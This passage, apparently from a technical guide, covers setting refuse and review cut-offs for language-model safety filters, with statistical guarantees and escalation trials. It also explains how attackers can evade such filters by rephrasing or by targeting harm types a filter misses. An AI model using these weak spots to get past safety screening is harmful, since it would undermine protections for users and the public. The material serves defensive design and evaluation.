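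These bounds are averages over all the calibration sets that Chang and colleagues might have drawn, but an operator has only one set. According to the formula from Tong and colleagues, in about 44% of calibration sets the procedure would put ℓ so high that more than 5% of all harmful prompts fall in the comply band. In about 27%, it would put h so low that more than 5% of benign prompts fall in the refuse band. In one set out of 20, the true share of harmful prompts in the comply band would exceed 8.9%. To be 95% sure of staying within each budget with the same 175 prompts, an operator would have to put ℓ just below the second-lowest harmful score and h just above the highest benign one.

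The calculation can also put ℓ above h, when the score separates the two groups so well that the fifth-lowest harmful score is higher than the third-highest benign one. If the raw cut-offs are ℓ = 0.70 and h = 0.57, for example, RISA swaps them, so the comply band ends at 0.57 and the refuse band starts at 0.70. Both bands shrink, so both bounds still hold. But any single cut-off between 0.57 and 0.70 would also meet both budgets, so an operator with expensive reviews could omit the middle band. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread and 5% budgets, the cut-offs cross once the two averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The three RISA probes had gaps of 3.2 to 4.3 on a separate test set, so crossing could plausibly happen in practice, though real scores are rarely bell-shaped.

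The procedure gave different pairs for the three models that Chang and colleagues tested:

| Model | ℓ | h |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Every model had the same calibration prompts and error budgets. But each has its own probe and Platt scaling, so the same prompt gets a different score on each model, and the fifth-lowest score among the harmful prompts also differs.

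The bounds also don't carry over to prompts from another source. Llama had answered 98 of the harmless XSTest prompts, and RISA replaced 12 of those answers (12.2%) with refusals. On harmless OR-Bench prompts, it replaced 10 of 192 answers (5.2%). Both rates exceed the bound of 3.9%. Chance could easily explain the excess on OR-Bench, but probably not the excess on XSTest.

### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a cut-off as a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that a candidate cut-off exceeds the error budget, and the operator may use that cut-off only if labelled calibration data make the assumption implausible. The chosen cut-off is then within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data. Tong and colleagues also give this stronger kind of guarantee, but *Learn then Test* extends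 it to error rates that can go up or down as the cut-off rises. One example is the false omission rate, the share of answered requests that are harmful, which falls if a higher cut-off mostly adds harmless requests to those answered.

Messoudi and Mansar apply the method to a system with a single cut-off. They cap the false omission rate at α and proceed as follows:

1. Choose up to 200 candidate cut-offs from separate data, add 0 and 1, and put them in order from lowest to highest.
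2. For the first candidate, count the calibration examples that score below it (N) and the harmful ones among them (K).
3. Calculate p, the probability of finding K or fewer harmful examples among N if the true share were exactly α. This is Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to K.
4. If p is at most δ, certify the candidate and go on to the next. If not, stop.
5. Use the highest certified cut-off. If there is none, refuse everything.

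Messoudi and Mansar set δ at 10%. They skip any candidate cut-off that leaves too few answered examples to pass the test even if none are harmful, because the first such cut-off would fail and end the sequence immediately.

The table shows a run with a 5% budget. The counts are invented.

| Candidate | Answered (N) | Harmful (K) | Observed rate | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.04 | certified |
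| 0.10 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.06 | certified |
| 0.15 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 0.26 | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.20 | 400 | 13 | 3.3% | – | not tested |

The operator uses 0.10. The third candidate fails even though its observed rate is below 5%, because a cut-off with a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or fewer harmful examples about a quarter of the time. The fourth would have passed with p = 0.06 if the operator had tested it.

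The procedure ignores that fourth candidate because stopping at the first failure allows every test to use the full 10%. It can certify a cut-off that breaks the budget only if the first such candidate in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, however many candidates follow, provided the operator fixes the order without looking at the calibration data.

The main alternative, the Bonferroni correction, tests every candidate in any order but divides δ by the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, a cut-off would pass only if p were at most 0.0005. A cut-off with no observed errors would need 149 answered examples to pass at a 5% budget, compared with 45 under fixed-order testing. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-order testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni in their experiments.

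The order matters too, since a poor one can stop the sequence early. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compared several orders for a system that decides which of a language model's answers to keep. In 300 trials at its main error target, Bonferroni never certified a policy, while the two orders based on estimated prices certified one in 23 and 22 trials. With a target of 0.5%, no order certified a policy.

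### How often each method broke its budget

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways to set a cut-off. The naive method, the shortcut described earlier, uses the budget itself as the cut-off. The empirical method answers as many benign requests as it can while keeping the observed false omission rate within the budget. The third method is Learn Then Test. They tried six budgets on each of 47 combinations of model and dataset, for 282 settings. Four of the six datasets concerned moderation or safety, and the other two concerned document relevance. The table shows how many settings had a false omission rate above the budget on test data, out of those where the method returned a cut-off and the rate could be measured.

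| Budget | Naive | Empirical | Learn Then Test | No certified cut-off (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 | 37 |
| 10% | 22 of 38 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 27 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 | 23 |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 19 of 34 | 3 of 29 | 18 |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 20 of 44 | 4 of 34 | 13 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 | 11 |
| All | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 12 of 153 (7.8%) | 129 of 282 |

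The empirical method exceeded its error budget about half the time, as in the simulation by Tong and colleagues. The excess was usually small, averaging 1.2 percentage points across all its settings and never exceeding 8.6. The naive method exceeded its budget less often but sometimes by much more, because its errors depend on how badly calibrated the score is. In the worst case, 78% of the answered requests were harmful, compared with a budget of 5%. Learn Then Test exceeded its budget by at most 3.5 points.

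The 7.8% is consistent with the promised 10%, but isn't a strict test of that promise. The settings share datasets, so they are far from independent. The test sets have only 250 to 1,050 examples, so some of the recorded violations are probably noise, and some true violations may have been missed.

Learn Then Test had a low violation rate partly because it certified no cut-off in 129 settings (46%). In those settings, the system has to refuse every request, which is safe but makes it useless. A better score reduces the problem. Extra training increased the number of settings where the small open model Kev had a certified cut-off from 13 to 31 out of 36.

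The certified cut-off is sometimes less cautious than the naive one. On WildGuardMix with a 15% budget, 68.7% of benign prompts were answered under the naive cut-off for Jev, and 3.3% of all answered prompts were harmful (the false omission rate). Under the certified cut-off, 96.8% of benign prompts were answered, and the false omission rate was 12.8%. Jev's scores overstated the risk around that cut-off, so testing the cut-off directly allowed more of the budget to be used.

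### Which error the budget caps

A cap on the false omission rate is very different from a cap on the harmful compliance rate. The table shows 10,000 requests under three conditions. In the first two columns, the service uses the same cut-off and answers 4% of harmful requests and 80% of benign ones. In the third, it answers everything.

| | Half the requests harmful | 1% harmful | 1% harmful, no filter |
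|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 200 of 5,000 | 4 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Benign requests answered | 4,000 of 5,000 | 7,920 of 9,900 | 9,900 of 9,900 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| False omission rate | 4.8% | 0.05% | 1% |

If 1% of traffic is harmful, a service with no filter meets a 5% budget for false omissions. The same budget was demanding for Messoudi and Mansar because 44% to 67% of the examples in their moderation and safety test sets were harmful. An operator who copied their budget and certified a cut-off on a sample of ordinary traffic would learn almost nothing from the certificate.

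One way to avoid this is to convert the budget with the earlier formula for the false omission rate. To keep harmful compliance below 5% when 1% of requests are harmful and the service wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, the false omission rate has to stay below about 0.05%. The other way is to test the harmful compliance rate directly. The steps of Learn Then Test stay the same, except that N is now the number of harmful calibration examples and K is the number of those that score below the cut-off. Direct testing is better for most safety screening, because the budget doesn't become easier to meet when attacks are rare.

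### How many examples a budget requires

Even a perfect result certifies nothing if the sample is too small. With no errors in n examples, p equals (1 − α)ⁿ, so the operator needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With one error, the number is considerably higher.

| Budget | No errors, 90% confidence | One error, 90% confidence | No errors, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 59 |
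| 1% | 230 | 388 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues use the same formula, though their text swaps the 45 and the 29.

Only answered examples count towards the sample size for the false omission rate, so an operator who answers half the sample must label about twice as many examples in total. For harmful compliance, only harmful examples count. With RISA's 100 harmful prompts, an operator could not certify a harmful compliance rate below 2.3% at 90% confidence, even if none of the prompts scored below ℓ.

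The minimum is also optimistic because it applies only if the sample contains no errors. If the budget is 0.1% and the true error rate is half that, the chance of finding no errors in 2,302 examples is only about 32%. An operator who wants a good chance of certifying a cut-off needs many more examples or a true error rate far below the budget.

It is harder to guarantee that a cut-off stays within its error budget when the harm is rare. Tong and colleagues analysed 6,365 records from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, and only 60 of the records preceded a state-led mass killing. If half of those 60 are used to choose the cut-off, no budget below 7.4% for missed killings can be certified at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggest that a 20% budget might be reasonable if users can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. A service that screens for weapons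 requests may be in the same position, with thousands of labelled requests but only a few dozen real examples of the harm.

The same calculation gives a confidence limit for any measured error rate. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing this few errors or fewer would be exactly δ. For 12 errors in 300 examples, the observed rate is 4%, but the 90% upper limit is about 5.9%. Certifying a cut-off means checking that this limit is within the budget. An operator can also compute the limit on the final test set and report it alongside the observed rate.

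All these figures assume independent examples and correct labels. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* averaged 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By a standard approximation, 1,000 such answers contain about as much information as 370 independent ones. Errors are also correlated across several rewrites of one attack or several attempts by one tester. The simplest remedy is to keep one example from each group. Wrong labels matter most for small budgets. If labellers mistake one harmless request in 1,000 for a harmful one, those mistakes alone use up a 0.1% budget for false omissions.

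An operator with two cut-offs usually wants both budgets to hold at once. If it chooses ℓ and h in separate series of tests, the chances of failure add up, so it should give each series half of the total allowed. For 90% confidence that both budgets hold, each series needs 95% confidence, which raises the minimum for a 5% budget from 45 examples to 59. *When to Forget* (2026), a paper on choosing what an AI agent should drop from its working context, splits its 5% error level between two risks in this way. The operator can avoid the split by testing pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order and certifying a pair only if it passes every test. This works because a bad pair breaks at least one budget and has at most a 10% chance of passing that budget's test.

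### Available software

The Python library MAPIE can test pairs of cut-offs. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* shows the procedure for a language model that judges whether an answer contains claims its source doesn't support. Scores up to a lower cut-off count as "not hallucinated" and scores from an upper cut-off as "hallucinated". In between, the judge abstains. The operator supplies:

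- a function that turns a score and a pair of cut-offs into a decision;
- a grid of pairs in which the upper cut-off is at least as high as the lower;
- a target for each risk and a confidence level;
- the quantity to optimise among the pairs that pass.

The example requires at least 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts and 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts to be correct, with at most 20% abstentions, at 90% confidence. For each pair of cut-offs, MAPIE records the largest p-value across the three risks, so a pair passes only if it passes the test for all three. Three pairs passed, and MAPIE selected the one with the fewest abstentions, 0.40 and 0.50.

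The example also includes a naive choice based only on the observed rates, which set both cut-offs at 0.40 and led to no abstentions. On the test data, 80.6% of the naive pair's "hallucinated" verdicts were correct, just above the 80% target. The tested pair reached 87.3% and abstained on 8.1% of cases. MAPIE generated the judge's scores at random from two fixed distributions, so the example demonstrates the software but does not measure how well real judges perform.

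An operator who adapts the code for screening should change the risks it targets. The first two targets are shares of verdicts, so they depend on prevalence, and half of the answers in the example are hallucinated. The two score distributions imply that the pair of cut-offs wrongly accepts 6.4% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 12.5% of correct ones. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of requests were harmful, about 93% of refusals would be wrong.

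The R package nproc implements the method of Tong and colleagues. A newer R package, *HNPclassifier* (2026), handles several ordered classes, such as benign, borderline and gravely harmful. It picks the cut-offs one after another from held-out scores and limits the chance of placing an item in too mild a class. The package suits a service whose labels record severity.

### Requests that differ from the calibration data

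None of these guarantees covers a change in the distribution of requests. However, if only the prevalence of harmful requests rises, caps on harmful compliance and false refusals still hold, but a cap on the false omission rate may not.

Both kinds of cap fail when attackers adapt. In the worked example, the cut-off ℓ = 0.355 lets through 5% of harmful requests. If attackers learn to phrase their requests so that the average harmful score drops from 2 to 1, the same cut-off lets through 26%. More calibration data from before the change would only make the operator more confident in the outdated figure. Messoudi and Mansar say that their benchmarks don't establish how the method performs under such a shift, and that keeping the risk under control would require periodic recalibration or methods designed for changing data.

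The budgets limit an average over all harmful requests, so a model that answers 5% of them overall might answer half of one kind that makes up a tenth of the total and none of the others. An attacker who discovers that kind can send only requests of that kind, without inventing anything new. An operator can look for such gaps by calculating the harmful compliance rate for each kind of harm separately, but each rate needs its own sample of the size given above.

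## Deciding what happens between the cut-offs

The error budgets above limit only direct errors. A service can meet both budgets and still make many more errors in the middle band. To find the error rates that users and victims experience, an operator has to count errors from the third action too.

### The errors of the whole system

As in the cost formulas, let β be the share of harmful middle-band requests that the reviewer wrongly answers, and α the share of benign ones that it wrongly refuses. F₁ and F₀ are again the shares of harmful and benign requests that score below a cut-off, and π is the prevalence. Then

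- harmful compliance rate = F₁(ℓ) + β × (F₁(h) − F₁(ℓ))
- false refusal rate = 1 − F₀(h) + α × (F₀(h) − F₀(ℓ))
- review load = π × (F₁(h) − F₁(ℓ)) + (1 − π) × (F₀(h) − F₀(ℓ))

For the first example of 10,000 requests, the formulas give the same 15% and 2% as the direct count, and a review load of 4.6%.

The formulas assume that the model answers every request the system lets through. If the model refuses some of them on its own, harmful compliance is lower and false refusals are higher than calculated.

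The reviewer has to make fewer errors in the band than a single cut-off t between ℓ and h, which would decide every request there without any reviews. In the worked example with two bell curves, ℓ = 0.355 and h = 1.645 leave 31.1% of each class in the band. A single cut-off at 1 gets 35% of those requests wrong in each class, which makes the total error rate 15.9% for both. A reviewer that also gets 35% wrong produces the same total error rates, while one that gets 10% wrong reduces both to 8.1%.

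One test suggests that requests in the band can be much harder to judge than the rest. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a fast guard that was wrong on 17.2% of all cases. When it handed off the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the other half fell to 5.5%. It must therefore have been wrong on about 28.9% of the cases it handed off, so a reviewer is useful only if their error rate on those cases is lower than that.

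### A second model

A larger, slower model usually reviews the prompts that fall between the cut-offs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe decides the prompts with extreme scores and a Gemini model decides the rest. The paper uses a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of prompts, this error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The error rose again when Flash decided more prompts than at the best setting.

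The two models had different weaknesses. Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while the probe missed 26.3%. On a set of known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.7% and the probe 2.4%. A wider band lets Flash correct more of the probe's mistakes but also overrule more of the probe's correct decisions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that has no refuse band at the first stage. A probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges were flagged. This lets the operator set a very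 low comply cut-off, since a false alarm by the probe leads only to a second check.

The first stage needs to use little compute because every request goes through it. In an earlier version, this stage was a small language model that escalated about 10% of traffic and used roughly 77% of the system's total compute. Replacing it with a probe and escalating less traffic reduced total compute about eightfold.

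Loads this low are possible because most traffic is plainly harmless. On a difficult test set, the second model may have to check a much larger share. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. On PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation benchmark, the pair's F1 on prompts was 77.4% when the larger model checked 43% of them and 81.1% when it checked 62%.

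### Checking the response, or asking a person

A reviewer can also wait for the model to write its response and judge that. The reviewer then sees what would reach the user, information that no prompt score contains. It also has to see the prompt, because a response can look harmless until one knows the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt against an older pair of classifiers that check the two separately. Testers found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the new system and 0.019 in the old one. Those rates come from only 2 and 13 weaknesses, so the difference could easily be chance.

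Response checks can run while the model is still writing. The fast guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* checked harmful answers one sentence at a time and stopped 95.0% of them early, typically 7% of the way in. With the same cut-off, it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. A check that runs after every sentence has many chances to raise a false alarm, so an operator should measure its false refusal rate per answer rather than per sentence.

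Human reviewers can ask a user for more information, and they are less likely than another model to repeat the first model's mistakes. But if a service received a million requests a day and sent 5.5% of them to people who needed two minutes for each, it would need about 230 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Human review is therefore realistic only for a very narrow band, or for the few cases that a second model has singled out. It also suits slower decisions, such as whether an AI agent may carry out an irreversible action.

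### Partial and safe answers

A partial answer is an alternative to answering fully or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, one model scores each response for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the safety score times the helpfulness score. A detailed but dangerous answer might get 0 × 1 = 0 and a flat refusal 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while a safe overview might get 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Offering help with a permitted alternative also counts as helpful.

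The older method trained models to judge the user's intent and then comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3, for example, gave full technical details when asked about setting off fireworks, but refused when the question sounded slightly more suspicious.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe as the other model on clearly benign or malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and safety advice the second-lowest. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.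 They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5's reasoning version were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in much more than safety training, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift.

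GPT-5 chooses the kind of response without using a score interval. An operator with a separate risk score could instead instruct the model to give only a general answer in the middle band. The cost formulas for a fallible reviewer still apply if we set d = 0 and let α be a benign user's loss from a general answer as a share of their loss from a refusal, and β the harm of a general answer as a share of the harm of a full one. Some band is worthwhile whenever α + β is below 1. A general answer that does 10% of the harm and leaves a benign user with 40% of the loss meets that condition, with a sum of 0.5, even though it provides no new information about the user.

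In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose the action by the type of risk. Their model, PACT, first gives the request a risk label, and a policy then maps each label to "comply", "guide" or "reject". Guiding means declining the harmful part, explaining why and offering something constructive. Operators can let the model comply with requests on some risky topics, such as pharmacology in a medical service, but not with requests that pose critical risks, such as those about biological weapons.

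Guiding carries risk. When PACT guided users on critical topics instead of rejecting their requests, its average helpfulness rose from 0.169 to 0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of safe responses fell from 98.4% to 95.9%, making unsafe responses about two and a half times as common. Si and colleagues prefer guiding because it improves their combined score, which adds the helpfulness of safe responses and subtracts that of unsafe ones. Under that score, a helpful safe response offsets an equally helpful dangerous one, which is far too lenient for weapons.

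An operator can use the score to determine whether a request falls between the cut-offs, and the label to determine whether the service then gives a partial answer or sends the request to a reviewer.

The option that adds the least work is to leave the model's own response unchanged, as RISA does. The answering model then serves as the reviewer, so α and β are its own error rates on requests in the band. This can work well with a model that has thorough safety training. With the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 89% of the unsafe XSTest prompts without a filter, this is nearly the same as answering everything in the band.

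### Bands set by uncertainty

Some systems trigger a review when the classifier is unsure, instead of setting two cut-offs on the risk score. With two classes, this is Chow's reject option, a band centred on 0.5. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), for example, runs the more compute-intensive parts of its monitor only if the estimated probability of harm is between τ and 1 − τ.

Centring the band on a different cut-off can escalate too many texts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that escalates every text scoring within 0.15 of the cut-off. The cut-off for toxic language was also 0.15, so the band ran from 0 to 0.30 and included most of the texts. The paper recommends a margin of 0.05 in that case.

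With three classes, the prompts that a guard is least certain how to classify aren't always the riskiest. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for prompts in Bangla that divides the probability among "unsafe", "safe" and "safe-sensitive", which covers harmless questions on delicate subjects. The guard refuses a prompt if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if no class has a probability above 0.55. A prompt with probabilities of 0.05 unsafe, 0.48 safe and 0.47 safe-sensitive therefore goes to review, although the two harmless classes add up to 0.95. One with 0.42 unsafe, 0.56 safe and 0.02 safe-sensitive gets an answer, despite its much higher unsafe probability.

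In the tests, nobody carried out the reviews. A prompt marked for review received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, just like one that the guard refused. The guard alone wrongly flagged 20.0% of benign prompts, but the four complete systems failed to help with 39.3% to 44.4% of benign prompts. For prompts in regional dialects, the rates were 60.7% to 73.3%.

Most of the published percentages fit a test set of 96 harmful and 90 benign prompts, although the paper gives a total of 354. If the smaller counts are right, the guard refused 85 harmful and 18 benign prompts outright, and the review rule stopped another 5 harmful and 20 benign ones. A band that catches four benign prompts for every harmful one could still be useful if a competent reviewer then sorted them. Without a reviewer, it more than doubled the false refusals and added very little safety.

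### A trial of response review

Cognetti and Krishnamachari provide the most direct comparison of one cut-off with two. They ran 970 prompts from AdvBench and XSTest through two systems. The first was the filter described earlier, with Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B and a single cut-off at 0.50. The second answered prompts that scored below 0.30 and refused those that scored 0.90 or higher. For prompts in between, it let Qwen write a response, then blocked the response if Jev scored it at 0.50 or higher.

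They also calculated what the second system would have done without the review. Without it, Qwen's response stays unchanged in the middle band, so only the refuse cut-off matters.

| | No filter | One cut-off (0.50) | Two cut-offs (0.30, 0.90), no review | Two cut-offs with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench answered (of 520) | 349 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsafe XSTest answered (of 200) | 178 | 15 | 42 | 37 |
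| All harmful prompts answered | 73.2% | 2.4% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Safe XSTest refused (of 250) | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 4 (1.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Responses reviewed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |

The system with two cut-offs refused fewer than half as many benign prompts as the one with a single cut-off, but answered more than twice as many harmful ones. Jev scored the benign prompt "What is suicide?" at 0.59, so the single cut-off refused it. With two cut-offs, it fell in the middle band, and Qwen's response reached the user because it scored only 0.03. The reverse happened with a question about staging a massacre for a TV show. The single cut-off allowed it because it scored 0.41, but with two cut-offs the review blocked the response, which scored 0.64.

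The drop in false refusals came from raising the refuse cut-off from 0.50 to 0.90, which reduced them from 10.8% to 1.6%. The review then raised them to 4.0% and stopped 7 more harmful prompts. Lowering a single cut-off from 0.90 to 0.765 would also have raised false refusals to 4.0%, but it would have stopped about 14 more harmful prompts.

The reviewer was barely better than chance. It saw 79 responses, 36 to harmful prompts and 43 to safe ones, and blocked 7 of the 36 (19%) and 6 of the 43 (14%). So β was 81%, α was 14%, and Youden's J was about 0.05. In the system formula, the 40 harmful prompts that got an answer are the 11 that scored below ℓ plus the 29 that passed the review.

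The reviewer was Jev again, so it may well have shared the blind spots of the first score, and it had only the response to go on. This trial is therefore not enough to conclude that response review doesn't work in general.

The dataset also affects how often the band is used. Jev gave most AdvBench prompts very high scores, so only 3 of the 520 produced a response for review, too few to assess the reviewer on AdvBench alone. Of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, 33 produced one.

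For a fairer comparison, Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned both systems to the same limit on benign refusals, including the cut-off for the response score.

| Limit on benign refusals | Cut-offs | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused | Responses reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, tuned and tested on all prompts | 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 0.60 and 0.80 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
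| 10%, tuned and tested on all prompts | 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| | 0.45 and 0.55 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| 10%, tested on held-out prompts | 0.44 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0% |
| | 0.45 and 0.45 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0% |

At the 4% limit, the pair's advantage is about 5 of the 720 harmful prompts. The comparison also unfairly favored the pair, because a search over three cut-offs has far more chances than a search over one to find a setting that happens to suit the data. The advantage disappeared on held-out prompts. The search had set both cut-offs to 0.45, which leaves no middle band. One split of this size can't prove that review is useless, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari reasonably suggest that a carefully tuned single cut-off may be better when simplicity matters.

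The study identified Qwen's own refusals by searching for 14 stock phrases, and all these rates depend on that method. One of Qwen's three apparent refusals of safe prompts was a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Some of the 29 responses that the search counted as answers after the review may have been safe to release, so the reviewer may be better than its β suggests. One of the researchers read the 13 blocked responses and judged 7 harmful and 6 safe.

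### Escalation when the first score is confidently wrong

Lan and colleagues tested a much stronger reviewer, GPT-5.5. Jev or one of the Prompt Guard classifiers scored each of their 47,611 prompt-injection examples, and GPT-5.5 decided the ones the first model was least certain about. They widened the band of scores sent to GPT-5.5 until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks.

| First model | Inputs escalated | Attacks missed | Benign inputs blocked |
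|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.55% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.69% |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.84% |

Every first model had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, so the reviewer made nearly all the decisions. The small differences between the rows mean little, since the study gives no confidence intervals. Lan and colleagues found these settings using the test labels, so an operator could not have chosen them in advance.

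The system blocked so many benign inputs largely because of the cut-off used for its reviewer, GPT-5.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, GPT-5.5 misses 17.1% of attacks, and a system that sends it nearly every attack would miss about as many. Lan and colleagues had therefore lowered the cut-off to 0.0527, where GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 98.6% of benign inputs in tuning. A reviewer is also a classifier, with a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, and this one could catch nearly all attacks only by refusing nearly all inputs.

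The escalation rate is high partly because 88.2% of the test inputs are attacks. To miss at most 1% of attacks, the system can let through only 419 of the 41,981. The larger Prompt Guard classifier scored 39,119 attacks below 0.5, so at least 38,700 of them, or 81% of all inputs, had to go to the reviewer, even if the classifier could have picked out exactly those attacks. For Jev, the same calculation gives 56%.

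Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks, but the reviewer would still have to check a large share of it. Jev itself flagged only 4.8% of benign inputs at a cut-off of 0.5, while the whole system blocked 45.8%, so the reviewer must have received and blocked at least 41% of benign inputs. If attacks made up 1% of inputs and the scores were otherwise the same, at least about 41% of traffic would need a review. With the Prompt Guard classifiers, the minimum would be about 30%.

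The first models were often confidently wrong. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard classifier missed had an average score of 0.01, so an uncertainty rule would escalate them among the last. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which inputs are escalated.

The mix of test inputs also distorts the costs. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Refusing every input would have cost only 0.12, because so few were benign. We therefore can't tell from this test whether review would be worth its cost on ordinary traffic.

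### When a middle band earns its cost

A reviewer that chooses between answering and refusing is worth having only if it has information or ability that the first score lacks. The information might be the response, read together with the prompt, or the user's reply to a follow-up question. The ability usually comes from a larger model or a human expert. The reviewer also has to be right on the requests that the first score gets wrong.

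*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a system that refuses a request only if two models both flag it. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and each model flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones. Of the requests the first model flags, 8.3% are harmful. If the two models' errors are independent, both models flag 81% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones, so 45% of refused requests are harmful. If the second model always repeats the first one's mistakes, that share stays at 8.3%. The paper warns that models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that prompting one model twice adds latency without adding a second detector.

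Combining different kinds of model seems to work better than combining similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the two classifiers took more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the gain may be somewhat exaggerated.

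An operator should always compare the complete system with the simplest alternative. *False Floors* (2026) does this for systems that send most requests to a cheap model and escalate the risky ones to a more expensive model. In one case, escalation reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 5.94% to 0.27%. In twelve others, all variants of a single cheap model that by itself caused no harm in the tests, escalation raised the rate by 0.27 percentage points.

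For a safety filter, the simplest alternative to the band is a single cut-off with the same false refusal rate. The operator should compare the two on held-out prompts and set ℓ = h if the band doesn't reduce harmful compliance by enough to justify the reviews. The comparison needs many harmful requests that fall in the band, and these are scarce. Cognetti and Krishnamachari had only 36, so their reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

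## Retuning after complaints, new attacks or a new model

An operator rarely keeps its first pair of cut-offs for long. Users complain about refusals, attackers find wording that gets through, or the company replaces the model behind the filter. The operator then usually makes a change to reduce one kind of error, which tends to affect the other kind too.

A biologist who gets a refusal may complain to the company, but someone who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it. An operator that retunes in response to complaints will therefore keep raising its cut-offs unless it also measures harmful compliance.

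### Raising the refuse cut-off

In the earlier example with two bell curves, benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 2, and the cut-offs are ℓ = 0.355 and h = 1.645. If the operator raises h to 2.326 after complaints, outright refusals of benign requests fall from 5% to 1%. But outright refusals of harmful requests also fall, from 63.9% to 37.2%, and the requests no longer refused move into the middle band.

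If 1% of requests are harmful, reviews rise from about 3,110 to 3,540 per 10,000 requests. An operator that can't add reviewers has to narrow the review band from the other end by raising ℓ, to about 0.465 when almost all traffic is benign. The service then answers 6.2% of harmful requests without review instead of 5%. The last two rows of the table assume a reviewer who gets 10% of each class wrong.

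| | Before | h raised | h and ℓ raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ and h | 0.355 and 1.645 | 0.355 and 2.326 | 0.465 and 2.326 |
| Benign requests refused outright | 5% | 1% | 1% |
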